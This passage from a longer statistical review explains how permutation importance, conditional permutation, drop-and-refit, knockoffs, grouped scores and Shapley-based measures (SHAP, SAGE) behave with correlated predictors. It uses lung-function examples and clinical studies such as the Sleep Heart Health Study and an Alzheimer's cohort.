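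Part of that error arises because each correlated predictor also carries information about the other, which strengthens its association with the outcome even when its coefficient is fixed. In the ten-predictor simulation, the correlated pair has the steepest slopes when each predictor is used alone, at about 1.9 compared with 1.5 for predictor 10, so trees split on the pair often. Ranking the pair near the top misrepresents the coefficients but roughly reflects which predictors are most strongly associated with the outcome.

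Researchers can't raise the correlation between FEV1 and FVC in a clinical dataset to see what happens to importance. FVC's importance in a forest may be both lower than it would be without FEV1 in the model and higher than it would be if the forest had learned the true formula. The two papers warn about opposite mistakes in choosing predictors. Gregorutti and colleagues show that a fixed ranking can place two highly informative predictors below weaker ones because the two overlap. Hooker and Mentch's results imply that an analyst might keep both members of a redundant pair and discard a predictor with a larger coefficient.

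*MDA for random forests* (2021) shows that, with enough data, the forest version of permutation importance approaches a sum of three parts. Two are related to established measures of how much outcome variance a predictor accounts for. The third increases with the dependence between predictors, so the total is hard to interpret when they are correlated. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that if a model uses both of two nearly duplicate predictors, their importance need not approach zero as their correlation approaches 1. For example, if a linear model has coefficients of 0.4 for both FEV1 and FVC, each has an importance of 0.32 at any correlation. The paper counts this as a failure because either measurement could replace the other, but the score accurately describes how much that model uses FVC.

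### The extrapolation argument

Hooker and Mentch blame the forest's error mainly on extrapolation. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shuffling one of several correlated predictors creates implausible or impossible patients.
2. A flexible model had few or no such patients in its training data, so its predictions for them are unreliable.
3. Permutation importance averages the loss over all the shuffled patients, including these.
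4. The score therefore partly reflects predictions that the model will never make in the clinic.

Shuffling one of several correlated predictors can create implausible patients. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy creates about as many pregnant men as pregnant women. In spirometry, FEV1 is part of FVC, so a patient can't exhale 4 litres in the first second and only 2 litres in total, but shuffling FEV1 can produce exactly that record. The Bucharest sepsis data record each patient's clotting time in three units of measurement, and shuffling one leaves the other two unchanged. No correct prediction exists for such a record, yet the calculation compares the model's prediction with the outcome of the real patient whose value it replaced.

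How often this happens depends on the correlation. Suppose FEV1 and FVC are standardised and normally distributed, and a shuffled patient counts as implausible if the gap between the two values is larger than in 99.7% of real patients. The last column of the table gives the share of FEV1's importance that comes from implausible patients in a correctly specified linear model.

| Correlation | Implausible shuffled patients | Share of FEV1's importance |
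|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 13% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 78% |

The implausible patients created by permutation contribute disproportionately to the importance score because their FEV1 has usually changed the most. At a correlation of 0.9, most of the score comes from combinations of values that real patients rarely have. At 0.5, the problem is small. It therefore matters for near-duplicate measurements, but much less for the moderate correlations common between, say, age and blood pressure.

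A forest's prediction for an unusual patient can be unreliable because it comes from whichever training patients fall in the same leaves. Suppose only FEV1 affects the risk, which is 30% for patients with poor lung function and 10% for the rest. One tree splits on FEV1, and another splits on FVC because FEV1 was not available at that split. Both trees predict 30% for a real patient with low values of both. If shuffling gives this patient a high FVC, the first tree still predicts 30%, but the second predicts 10%. The average falls to 20%, so FVC appears important although it has no effect on the risk.

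Hooker and Mentch show the same thing by simulation. They trained forests on 200 observations in which the outcome depended on only one of two predictors whose correlation was 0.9. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the relevant predictor where there was plenty of data, but on both predictors elsewhere. When they used neural networks instead, predictions in regions without data varied greatly from one fitted network to the next.

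A linear model also extrapolates, but in a straight line. In the simulations, that line was correct everywhere because the researchers had generated the outcome from a linear formula. Real outcomes may not follow one. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), an expanded version of the paper, states that large bias requires both correlated predictors and a flexible model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* uses Boston house prices to show that a regression can be flexible enough to produce such bias. A linear regression with products of every pair of predictors had the best held-out R² of three models, at 0.92. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its mean squared error by about 220. The total variance of house prices was only 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been more accurate.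 When the researchers kept the shuffled values consistent with the other predictors, the importance fell to 0.72. Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest's importance scores.

The premise therefore holds only for some models and datasets, and the type of model is an unreliable guide to which ones. A logistic regression with many interaction terms deserves as much suspicion as a forest. A simple check is to compare the model's predictions before and after shuffling. In the housing example, shuffling produced a long tail of absurd prices. A clinical model's predicted risks always lie between 0% and 100%, so such a tail would be easier to see in the log-odds.

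The premise that permutation importance averages over all shuffled patients follows from its definition, which gives each patient equal weight. But this does not establish how much the implausible patients change the scores. If a model's predictions for them happen to be sensible, including them does little harm. Gregorutti and colleagues' forests also made predictions for such patients, and their scores still agreed with the theory.

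A model's predictions for unusual combinations of FEV1 and FVC can affect real decisions. A clerk may type FEV1 into the wrong box, or a hospital may replace a missing FVC with the average value and so create a record with a very low FEV1 and a normal FVC. A model may also be used in a specialist clinic where patients with severely narrowed airways are common. But shuffling simulates these events poorly. At a correlation of 0.9, it makes a third of the patients implausible, and it combines values without regard to which errors or patients a hospital is likely to encounter.

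The argument shows only that permutation importance can be a poor guide to which predictors matter for real patients when predictors are nearly duplicates and the model's predictions are erratic where it has no data. It does not show that every permutation score for a correlated predictor is too high.

### Should a score include behaviour away from the data?

Someone who wants to understand a particular model could argue that a faithful account should include how it behaves for implausible patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend a version of this position for Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. To calculate one predictor's contribution, SHAP fills in values for other predictors that it treats as unknown. One version ignores correlations when filling them in, much as shuffling does, while another uses values that fit the known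 predictors. Chen and colleagues argue that the first is true to the model and the second true to the data, and that the right choice depends on the purpose.

They give an example of each. The first is a logistic regression that predicts whether loan applicants will default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and replaced them with average values one at a time, up to ten. The ranking that ignored correlations lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. That ranking makes sense for applicants who want to know what would change the bank's decision, because the bank will use the same model again.

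The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes and fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The version that accounted for correlations found more of the 40 genes because it assigned some importance to genes the lasso had left out. When they instead fitted an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads weight across correlated genes, the version that ignored correlations performed about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculation that accounted for correlations took six hours.

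A drawback of being true to the data is that SHAP can give importance to a predictor the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Their model didn't include body mass index, but the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gave it importance, because body mass index is correlated with waist circumference and other predictors. Permutation importance can't do this, because changing the values of a predictor the model doesn't use never changes the predictions, however the analyst chooses the new values. Choosing between the two versions of SHAP is therefore only partly like choosing between ways of shuffling.

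The evidence is also weaker for flexible models. Chen and colleagues tested only linear and logistic models, which apply the same simple formula to usual and unusual patients. They did not test a forest or a regression with many interactions, whose predictions can be erratic away from the data. In the housing regression, for example, one house had a predicted price of 6.0 and an actual price of 8.8, in thousands of dollars, but SHAP attributed +448 to the property-tax rate. Some of the predictions used in the calculation were as low as −1,000. That attribution accurately reflects how the regression extrapolates, but it would not help anyone understand the price of the house.

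Hooker and colleagues distinguish a "model audit", which describes one fitted model, from an attempt to learn about the underlying relationship, and direct their criticism at the latter. A hospital that wants to know how its model responds to mismatched inputs has good reason to include them, but a researcher who wants to know which blood tests help predict sepsis deaths does not. Even in an audit, a single score mixes the model's behaviour for real patients with its behaviour for impossible ones, so reporting the two separately would describe the model more accurately.

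### TRIP, a test for unreliable scores

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a way to detect extrapolation in random forests. Their test measures how far each shuffled patient is from the training patients on whom the forest bases its prediction:

1. Add a baseline predictor made of random numbers between 0 and 1, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one of the real predictors.
3. For each altered patient, find the training patients in the same leaf of every tree and calculate their average distance from the altered patient.
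4. Repeat the calculation after shuffling only the baseline predictor, which is independent of all the others.
5. Compare the two distances for each patient, and calculate the average difference.
6. Randomly swap the two distances within patients many times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the average difference is more extreme than the real one.

A small p-value suggests that shuffling the predictor makes the forest extrapolate more than shuffling an independent predictor does. The analyst can then decide whether to use a slower method, such as conditional permutation importance.

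In the first simulation, the outcome was the sum of eight predictors plus noise, and two of the predictors had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each independent predictor was well above 0.5. However, the correlated predictors also had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.29 for the others and the baseline, and shuffling them could increase the distances for that reason alone. A later simulation is more convincing because all its predictors came from the same normal distribution. It had two groups of three correlated predictors and two independent ones, and the independent predictors still had median p-values above 0.75.

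In that simulation, ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent predictors last among the eight, while conditional permutation importance ranked them first. In another test, the two related predictors were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation was zero, but each nearly determined the other, and TRIP detected the extrapolation, which a table of correlations would not have revealed.

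Weaker relationships gave less clear results. For three predictors with correlations of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Ordinary importance was only slightly higher than conditional importance, so these high p-values may be appropriate. Foote and Krizanc also applied the test to 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements. The measurements with the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance, including alcohol, had lower p-values than those with small gaps.

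TRIP works poorly with many predictors. Distances between patients become more alike as the number of measurements grows, so shuffling a correlated predictor becomes hard to distinguish from shuffling the baseline. In simulations with 50 to 150 observations, the p-values for correlated predictors rose as the number of predictors increased from 10 to 250. Other ways of measuring distance did not solve the problem, and larger samples helped only slightly. These samples were much smaller than most hospital datasets, so it is unclear how well TRIP would work with 40 laboratory tests from thousands of patients.

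Foote and Krizanc address correlation by combining related predictors before applying the test. In a prostate-cancer study, they summarized the activity of 630 genes in seven combined scores. The three scores with the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance also had the lowest p-values, but the test set contained only 34 patients and the results were not decisive. With this approach, the importance chart ranks combinations of genes, which may be harder to interpret than individual genes.

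TRIP also has no clear p-value threshold. Foote and Krizanc warn that the usual 0.05 may be unsuitable, because a small distortion can change the order of closely ranked predictors. In large datasets, however, even a trivial difference in distance can produce a tiny p-value, and the p-value doesn't measure how much the importance score has changed. The test also can't check a logistic regression, even one with interactions that extrapolate badly, because the distances depend on the leaves of trees.

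Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the truth and judge the test by whether it identifies predictors whose ordinary importance is higher. But a gap between the two scores is not enough to show that the ordinary score is wrong. In the ten-predictor simulation, the true formula gives each of the correlated pair an importance of 0.167 with ordinary shuffling. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* calculates only 0.033 when the new values have to fit the other predictors. The true formula makes no extrapolation errors, so the whole gap arises because the two methods measure different things. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also argues that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated predictors.

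## Measures that drop, group or condition on predictors, and Shapley-based scores

Ordinary permutation importance measures how much a fitted model depends on a predictor such as FVC. A clinic deciding whether to keep measuring FVC needs to know how much worse its predictions would be without it. These two quantities can differ greatly when FEV1 is also in the model.

### A worked example

Suppose walking distance equals FEV1 + FVC plus random noise. Both measurements are standardised, so each has a coefficient of 1 and a variance of 1. An analyst who knows this formula could score FVC by squared error in several ways:

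- Ordinary permutation shuffles FVC among all patients.
- Conditional permutation gives each patient a new FVC that fits their FEV1.
- Drop-and-refit removes FVC and trains a new model on FEV1 alone.

| Correlation between FEV1 and FVC | Ordinary permutation | Conditional permutation | Drop-and-refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

These numbers follow from formulas that Hooker and Mentch prove for least-squares regression. Ordinary permutation gives twice the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance, which is 2 regardless of the correlation. Conditional permutation replaces this variance with the variance that remains once FEV1 is known. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the importance is 0.38.

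When FVC is dropped and the model is refitted, the coefficient of FEV1 rises from 1 to 1.9, so the new model recovers the part of FVC that FEV1 predicts. It loses only the part that FEV1 cannot predict, which has a variance of 0.19. As before, refitting avoids the doubling.

FEV1 gets the same scores as FVC. Together the two measurements explain 3.8 units of variance (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9), but dropping either one reduces the explained variance by only 0.19, because the other carries most of the same information. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach zero. Someone reading the chart could conclude that lung function is unrelated to walking distance, even though the model's only predictors are measures of lung function.

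Removing both measurements and refitting gives the full score of 3.8, and shuffling them together gives 7.6. The individual scores alone don't determine these joint scores. Hooker and Mentch therefore consider removing or shuffling pairs of predictors together, and then retraining, the most reliable check they know.

### Conditional permutation

Strobl and colleagues introduced conditional permutation for random forests in 2008 and motivated it with a study of hospitals by Silber and Rosenbaum. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among patients who are equally ill. A model that includes severity of illness therefore gains little from the complication rate. Ordinary permutation can still rank the complication rate highly if some of the trees use it as a substitute for severity.

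Their procedure for a predictor such as FVC has four steps:

1. Choose the predictors to condition on, for example those whose correlation with FVC is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect every cut-off at which the tree splits on these predictors, and use the cut-offs to divide all patients into cells.
3. Shuffle FVC only among out-of-bag patients in the same cell, and measure the fall in the tree's accuracy.
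4. Average the falls over all trees.

If a tree splits FEV1 at 2 and 3 litres, patients below 2 litres exchange FVC values only with each other. The matching is approximate, since a patient with an FEV1 of 2.1 litres can still receive the FVC of someone with 2.9. Conditioning on more predictors makes the cells smaller and the matches closer. But a patient who is alone in a cell always gets their own value back, so the importance falls to zero when the cells are very small.

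Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation on simulated data with twelve predictors, four of which were correlated with each other at 0.9. Two of these four had coefficients of 5, and two independent predictors had coefficients of −5. Ordinary permutation ranked the correlated pair far above the independent pair. Conditional permutation gave the two pairs almost equal importance, which Strobl and colleagues present as a better reflection of the coefficients.

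The near-tie is less reassuring than it looks. With exact conditioning in the true linear model, each correlated predictor would score only about 13% as much as an independent one, because the other three predict most of its variation. The coarse cells probably left much of the correlation in place, and the forest's bias towards correlated predictors may have raised their scores further. In a similar simulation, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* found that the correlated pair scored below the independent pair when the forest tried three or eight predictors at each split. The paper objects that this doesn't match the model that generated the data. The scores don't match the coefficients, but conditional importance should be lower for predictors that overlap. A more serious problem is that the independent pair's scores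 varied a great deal between simulations.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe a scale that runs from "marginal" importance, which ignores all the other predictors, to "partial" importance, which counts only what a predictor adds to them. They give the example of two new screening tests for a disease. A clinic that can afford only one test should pick the one more strongly associated with the disease, but a clinic that already uses an established test should pick whichever new test adds more to it, which may be the weaker of the two on its own.

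A p-value threshold in the software sets the position on this scale. The program tests each predictor's association with FVC and conditions on those with p-values below the threshold. Since p-values shrink as samples grow, the same threshold leads to stricter conditioning in a large hospital database than in a small trial, and the two sets of scores would not be comparable. Debeer and Strobl's version of the program is faster and more stable than the original and also works with forests from other software.

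Neither end of the scale is correct. According to *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, it is "not outright wrong" for ordinary permutation to give a high score to a predictor that is merely correlated with an influential one. Such a score may still surprise people who are used to regression coefficients, which describe a predictor's association with the outcome when the other predictors are held fixed.

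Cells made from tree splits work only for trees. An alternative that works for any model predicts FVC from the other predictors by regression and shuffles the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. With a correlation of 0.9 between FVC and FEV1, a patient whose FEV1 is −1 has a predicted FVC of −0.9. If the actual FVC is −1.2, the residual is −0.3. When the shuffle replaces it with another patient's residual of 0.4, the new FVC is −0.5, which is still plausible.

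*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that, with enough data, this method draws values from the correct conditional distribution if the regression is accurate and the residuals are independent of the other predictors. Clinical data can violate the second condition. If FVC varies more among patients with narrowed airways than among healthy people, shuffling gives some healthy people residuals that only a sick patient would have.

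### Drop-and-refit

Drop-and-refit importance, or LOCO, needs no model of how the predictors are related. The analyst trains a model on all predictors, trains another with the same settings but without FVC, and subtracts the first model's held-out loss from the second's. Harrell's likelihood-ratio chi-square is based on the same idea, but it is for logistic regression and is computed on the training data.

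This measure best matches the clinic's decision about whether to keep measuring FVC. It is less suitable for explaining a model already in use, because the score depends partly on a second model that nobody will use. It also requires fitting a new model for each predictor.

Training two models creates a further problem, because they can differ for reasons unrelated to the predictor. The documentation of *xplainfi* gives an example with 5,000 simulated observations of four predictors. The outcome is 2 × x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The predictor x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is unrelated to the other variables. Dropping x4 from a random forest should make no difference. Its score was only 0.004, compared with 0.75 for x1, but it was still statistically significant, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³.

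The forest's default settings probably explain this. At each split, the program tries a random subset of the predictors, and the size of that subset is the square root of the total, rounded down. It therefore tries two predictors when there are four, but only one when there are three. Removing any of the four predictors, even a useless one, changes how the forest grows.

Hooker and Mentch avoid this by shuffling the predictor in the training data and retraining, which keeps the number of predictors the same. When they tried this on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 predictors, temperature ranked high with ordinary permutation but low after retraining. People do rent more bicycles in good weather, so the low rank more likely means that other predictors, such as the time of year, carried most of the same information.

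### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a simulated copy of a predictor that keeps the original's relationships with the other predictors but contains no extra information about the outcome. Formally, swapping any set of predictors with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all predictors and knockoffs unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries when selecting predictors from a long list.

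In the lung-function example, a knockoff of FEV1 has a correlation of 0.9 with FVC, as the real FEV1 does. One standard construction gives it a correlation of 0.8 with the real FEV1. Replacing FEV1 with such a close copy removes little information, so redundant predictors score low with this method too.

Analysts can feed the knockoff copy into the existing model, which is a form of conditional permutation, or retrain the model on the copy, which is a form of drop-and-refit that keeps the number of predictors constant. The choice depends on what the analyst wants to explain. The conditional predictive impact test uses the existing model and compares each patient's loss with the real value and with the copy. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, which studies donor organs and survival after transplants, considers this test but finds it of limited use because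 its results do not refer to the forest's own importance scores.

### Shuffling or dropping related predictors together

Grouping FEV1 and FVC addresses the problem that they hide each other's importance. To shuffle the two as a group, the analyst gives each patient both values from the same other patient. The new pair is always realistic in itself, so FEV1 never exceeds FVC. It can still be inconsistent with predictors outside the group, for instance when a small elderly woman receives the values of a tall young man. Conditional permutation of the whole group avoids this, and drop-and-refit also works for groups.

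The analyst has to choose the groups, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the walking-distance model also contains a fitness score that is independent of lung function and has a coefficient of 1.2. Dropping it raises the mean squared error by 1.2² = 1.44. Fitness ranks first if every predictor is listed separately, since FEV1 and FVC score 0.19 each, but lung function ranks first with 3.8 if FEV1 and FVC are grouped.

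Analysts can group predictors by correlation, as in scikit-learn's example of breast tumours, but they still have to decide how high a correlation must be. They can also group predictors by clinical meaning. For a clinic deciding what to measure, it makes sense to group predictors that come from the same test. One breath into a spirometer gives both FEV1 and FVC, so the clinic saves nothing by dropping only one of them.

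Larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more information, so a ranking partly reflects how broadly each group is defined. Groups can also overlap in content. A patient's blood-pressure tablets and blood-pressure readings may belong to different groups, and each group can then look unnecessary because the other carries similar information. An analyst who tries several groupings can get very different rankings and report only the most striking one, so the groups should be fixed before anyone sees the scores.

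### Lung function and stroke in the Sleep Heart Health Study

Researchers in the United States examined how medical papers use importance scores from random forests and compared two kinds of score on real data. They reviewed 50 health-related papers from March to August 2022 that cited Breiman's original article on random forests. Of these, 43 used a random forest as their main analysis, and 23 of those reported importance scores.

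| Type of importance score | Papers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation on out-of-bag patients, at least in part | 13 |
| Not stated | 8 |
| Depth of the splits in the trees | 1 |
| Boruta, which compares predictors with shuffled copies | 1 |

Only two of the 50 papers cited any work on the weaknesses of ordinary permutation importance, and two more alluded to such problems. Of these four, one tried to correct for them, two used the ordinary scores anyway, and one switched to a different kind of model.

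The researchers conclude that 22 of the 23 papers used a method with serious statistical flaws. That count includes the eight papers that did not name their method, so the review establishes that only 14 used a flawed one. Not naming the method is itself a serious problem, because a reader cannot interpret a score without knowing how it was calculated.

The second part used the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recorded the sleep of American adults aged 40 and over and then followed their health. The researchers trained a random forest to predict stroke within five years in 4,512 people who had never had a stroke, 124 of whom had one in that period. The 157 predictors included medications, blood pressure, lung function, questionnaires and 15 measurements from an overnight sleep recording. In cross-validation, with a risk cut-off of about 3%, the forest correctly classified 77% of the people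 who had a stroke and 71% of those who did not.

Ordinary permutation ranked FVC and forced expiratory volume as the two most important predictors, followed by age, height and previous coronary angioplasty. The two lung measurements had a correlation of 0.94, the second highest of any pair in the data.

For the other analysis, the researchers replaced predictors with knockoffs, retrained the forest and measured the loss of sensitivity (the share of strokes identified) and specificity (the share of people without stroke correctly classified). They did this for 7 broad groups, then for 26 narrower ones, and finally for 78 single predictors or small sets. Neither lung measurement stood out. The results for several others were:

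| Predictors replaced | Loss of sensitivity | Loss of specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 44 medications | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 30 measured medical risk factors | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 28 self-reported medical risk factors | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 15 sleep-recording measurements | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.032 | 0.013 |

The researchers found it hard to explain physiologically why lung function should be the leading predictor of stroke. A likely reason is that lung volume depends on age, height and sex, so a forest can use FVC as a summary of all three. Age and height ranked just below the lung measurements. A knockoff of FVC keeps FVC's relationship with age and height, so a forest retrained on the knockoff loses only the information that FVC adds to them. The low knockoff scores suggest that FVC adds little. They don't show that lung function is unrelated to stroke, or that it would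 be useless in a model with few other predictors.

Besides handling correlation differently, the ordinary and knockoff scores used different performance measures and cut-offs, which alone could explain part of their disagreement. The ordinary scores used accuracy at a 50% cut-off, which very few people's predicted risk of stroke would reach, while the knockoff scores used sensitivity and specificity at a 3% cut-off.

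The knockoff ranking is fragile because there were only 124 strokes. A loss of 0.056 corresponds to 7 strokes, a loss of 0.040 to 5 and a loss of 0.008 to 1. The losses for all the medications and all the measured risk factors therefore differ by about two people. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and give no confidence intervals. Their warning about the lung measurements is convincing, but they have too little data to determine which predictors of stroke matter most.

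Computing time is also an obstacle. Each knockoff score took 52 minutes on average, so all 111 would have taken four days on a single processor.

### Grouped scores in a model of Alzheimer's disease

Vik, Kociński and colleagues (2023), in *Functional activity level reported by an informant is an early predictor*, used both grouped permutation and grouped drop-and-refit. They studied 680 people with mild cognitive impairment, 320 of whom were later diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. A random forest used 11 predictors to classify people by whether they later received that diagnosis, and it classified 73% of 140 held-out people correctly.

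Three predictors were scores from one memory test, in which people try to recall a list of words. Two others were the times to complete parts A and B of the Trail Making Test, which measures attention and mental flexibility. Vik and colleagues shuffled or dropped the predictors from each test together.

With grouped permutation, the highest scores went to the memory test, a questionnaire about everyday activities that a relative fills in, and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The memory test and the questionnaire also scored highest with drop-and-refit, but the Trail Making Test was level with the hippocampus. The volume of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles had a negative score with both methods, so the forest did slightly better without it. Impurity importance, calculated separately for each memory score, had been highest for the questionnaire, followed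 by immediate recall, the hippocampus and delayed recall.

The paper describes the agreement between permutation, drop-and-refit and SHAP as consistent support for the questionnaire. This support is weaker than three separate studies would give, because all the scores come from the same people and the same split into training and test data. With 140 test patients, the 73% accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and repeating each shuffle 2,000 times, as Vik and colleagues did, doesn't reduce that uncertainty. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease also requires problems with daily life, so the questionnaire partly measures an early form of the outcome.

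### Shapley values

Grouping FEV1 and FVC avoids dividing the credit between them. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give a rule for dividing it. The players join one at a time, and each receives the increase in the total when they join. Since the increase depends on who has already joined, the rule averages it over all possible orders.

The earlier walking-distance regression, for example, has the formula 0.50 × FEV1, with a coefficient of zero for FVC. The two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. For a patient one standard deviation below average on both, the model predicts a walking distance 0.50 below average. The "players" are the two measurements, and the total to divide between them is −0.50.

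The calculation requires a prediction for when only FVC is known. The conditional version of SHAP fills in an FEV1 that fits. A patient with an FVC of −1 has an expected FEV1 of −0.9, so the prediction is −0.45. There are then two orders to average:

- If FEV1 joins first, it gets −0.50 and FVC gets 0.
- If FVC joins first, it gets −0.45 and FEV1 gets the remaining −0.05.

FEV1 therefore receives −0.275 on average and FVC −0.225.

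The marginal version ignores the correlation and averages the prediction over every patient's FEV1. Knowing FVC then doesn't change this average, so FVC gets 0 and FEV1 gets −0.50, whichever is added first.

### SHAP and SAGE

SHAP divides a single prediction in this way. SAGE applies the same rule to the model's performance across all patients, measured as the reduction in loss relative to a model with no predictors. In the example, FEV1 alone explains 0.25 of the variance in walking distance. FVC alone explains 0.45² = 0.2025 if the analyst fills in FEV1 values consistent with each patient's FVC, and both together explain 0.25.

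| Score | FEV1 | FVC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for one patient, marginal | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| SHAP for one patient, conditional | −0.275 | −0.225 | −0.50 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.149 | 0.101 | 0.25 |

SHAP uses the model's predictions but not the patients' outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes among patients would therefore not change an existing model's SHAP values, but it would sharply reduce its SAGE values. Average absolute SHAP values can rank a predictor highly if the model relies on it heavily, even when it makes the predictions worse. SAGE would give such a predictor a low or negative score.

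SAGE scores add up to the model's total performance, which permutation scores generally do not. SAGE also gives credit to redundant predictors. When FEV1 and FVC each have a coefficient of 1, SAGE gives each 1.9, half of the total of 3.8, whereas drop-and-refit gives each 0.19. But readers cannot tell from a score of 1.9 that either measurement could replace the other almost completely, because two unrelated predictors with somewhat larger coefficients would get the same score.

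The main objection to the conditional version is that it can credit a predictor the model never uses, as in the earlier example of body mass index. In the table, FVC receives 45% of the prediction and 40% of the performance, although its coefficient is zero. Similarly, in a simulation by Ewald and colleagues where one predictor affected the outcome only through a noisy copy of itself, conditional SAGE credited both the original and the copy. Crediting both is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome, but it would mislead a hospital checking whether a model uses patients' ethnicity, since ethnicity could receive a score just because it is correlated with a predictor the model does use.

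Marginal SAGE gives no credit to unused predictors, but like ordinary permutation it evaluates the model on implausible patients. The simulation by Ewald and colleagues also included two nearly identical predictors unrelated to the outcome. The fitted regression contained the term 0.36 × x1 − 0.36 × x2. In real data the two halves cancel, so the term is harmless, but it adds noise once the calculation separates x1 from x2. Ordinary permutation therefore made both predictors look useful, while marginal SAGE gave most of the predictors in this regression negative scores. The implausible house prices in the earlier SHAP example arose in the same way.

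Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of predictors. With 40 laboratory tests there are about a trillion subsets, so software usually samples only some of the orders in which predictors can be added. This sampling adds another source of random error to the scores.

### Matching the measure to the question

Ewald and colleagues' guide explains what each measure can establish about a predictor's relationship with the outcome. The table lists the main pairings of measure and relationship.

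| What the analyst wants to know | Suitable measures |
|---|---|
| Is the predictor associated with the outcome on its own? | Performance of a model trained on that predictor alone |
| Does it add information to all the other predictors? | Conditional permutation; drop-and-refit |
| Does it add information to a particular set of predictors? | Refitting that set with and without the predictor; permutation conditional on that set, under further assumptions |
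| Does it add information to at least one possible set? | Conditional SAGE |

A doctor might use the measure in the third row to find out whether a new blood test adds anything to age, sex and smoking history. Permuting a predictor conditional on a chosen set of other predictors is called relative feature importance. This is ordinary permutation if the set is empty and the usual conditional permutation if it contains all the other predictors.

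Ordinary permutation is not in the table because it answers the first question only if the predictor is independent of all the others among patients with the same outcome, which is rare in clinical data. The guide offers no clear interpretation of marginal SAGE. It also notes that a direct statistical test is often a simpler way to find out whether one predictor is associated with the outcome.

Model quality affects the conclusions from some measures more than others. If the true conditional permutation score is not zero, the predictor adds information, even if the model is poor. For drop-and-refit and SAGE, the same conclusion requires the best possible model. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn a real relationship.

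A predictor that affects the outcome can have zero importance even in the best possible model. In one of the guide's examples, a predictor affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average. A model trained to minimise squared error aims to predict the average, so it does not need this predictor. This cannot happen when the outcome is death or survival, because the probability of death determines the whole distribution.

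### Recent work on estimation and software

The guide leaves open whether conditional permutation or drop-and-refit works better in practice for measuring what a predictor adds. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue for conditional permutation, based on what happens when a predictor adds nothing.

Conditional permutation relies on two estimates, the risk model and the method that generates new values. A useless predictor's score approaches zero if either one is accurate, a property called double robustness. If the risk model correctly leaves out the predictor, even badly generated values don't change its predictions. If the generated values are right, the altered patients are statistically the same as real ones, so even a poor risk model performs equally well on both. Drop-and-refit instead subtracts the losses of two separately trained models, so a useless predictor scores zero only if the models'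 errors cancel. In linear models, the error of conditional permutation shrinks with the square of the estimation error, while the error of drop-and-refit shrinks only in proportion to it.

The *xplainfi* example fits this argument. The knockoff-based test, applied to a random forest on the same kind of simulated data, gave adjusted p-values of 0.11 for x2 and 0.40 for x4, so it flagged neither useless predictor, while the drop-and-refit test flagged both. This is only one simulated example, and the forest's default settings probably contributed to the failure of drop-and-refit.

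Double robustness helps to identify useless predictors, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate score for a useful one. The argument also works best if the predictors are easier to predict from each other than the outcome is from them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider this typical of measurements from a single device, but it is less obvious for hospital records that combine diagnoses, drugs and blood tests. They also propose Sobol-CPI, a corrected version of conditional permutation that estimates the same quantity as drop-and-refit. In the lung-function example, its target is 0.19 instead of 0.38.

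Shuffling residuals can produce values outside the range of the real data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* prevents this by using ranks to convert each predictor to a normal distribution, shuffling the residuals on that scale, and converting the results back. The new values have exactly the right distribution if the predictors are jointly normal after the first conversion (a Gaussian copula).

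The choice of method can change the result considerably. In the earlier housing regression, the method just described cut the importance of large-plot zoning from about 220 to 0.72, while knockoffs with the same conversion to a normal distribution left it at 54. Both methods are supposed to preserve the relationships among the predictors, so a paper that reports conditional importance should also state how the new values were generated.

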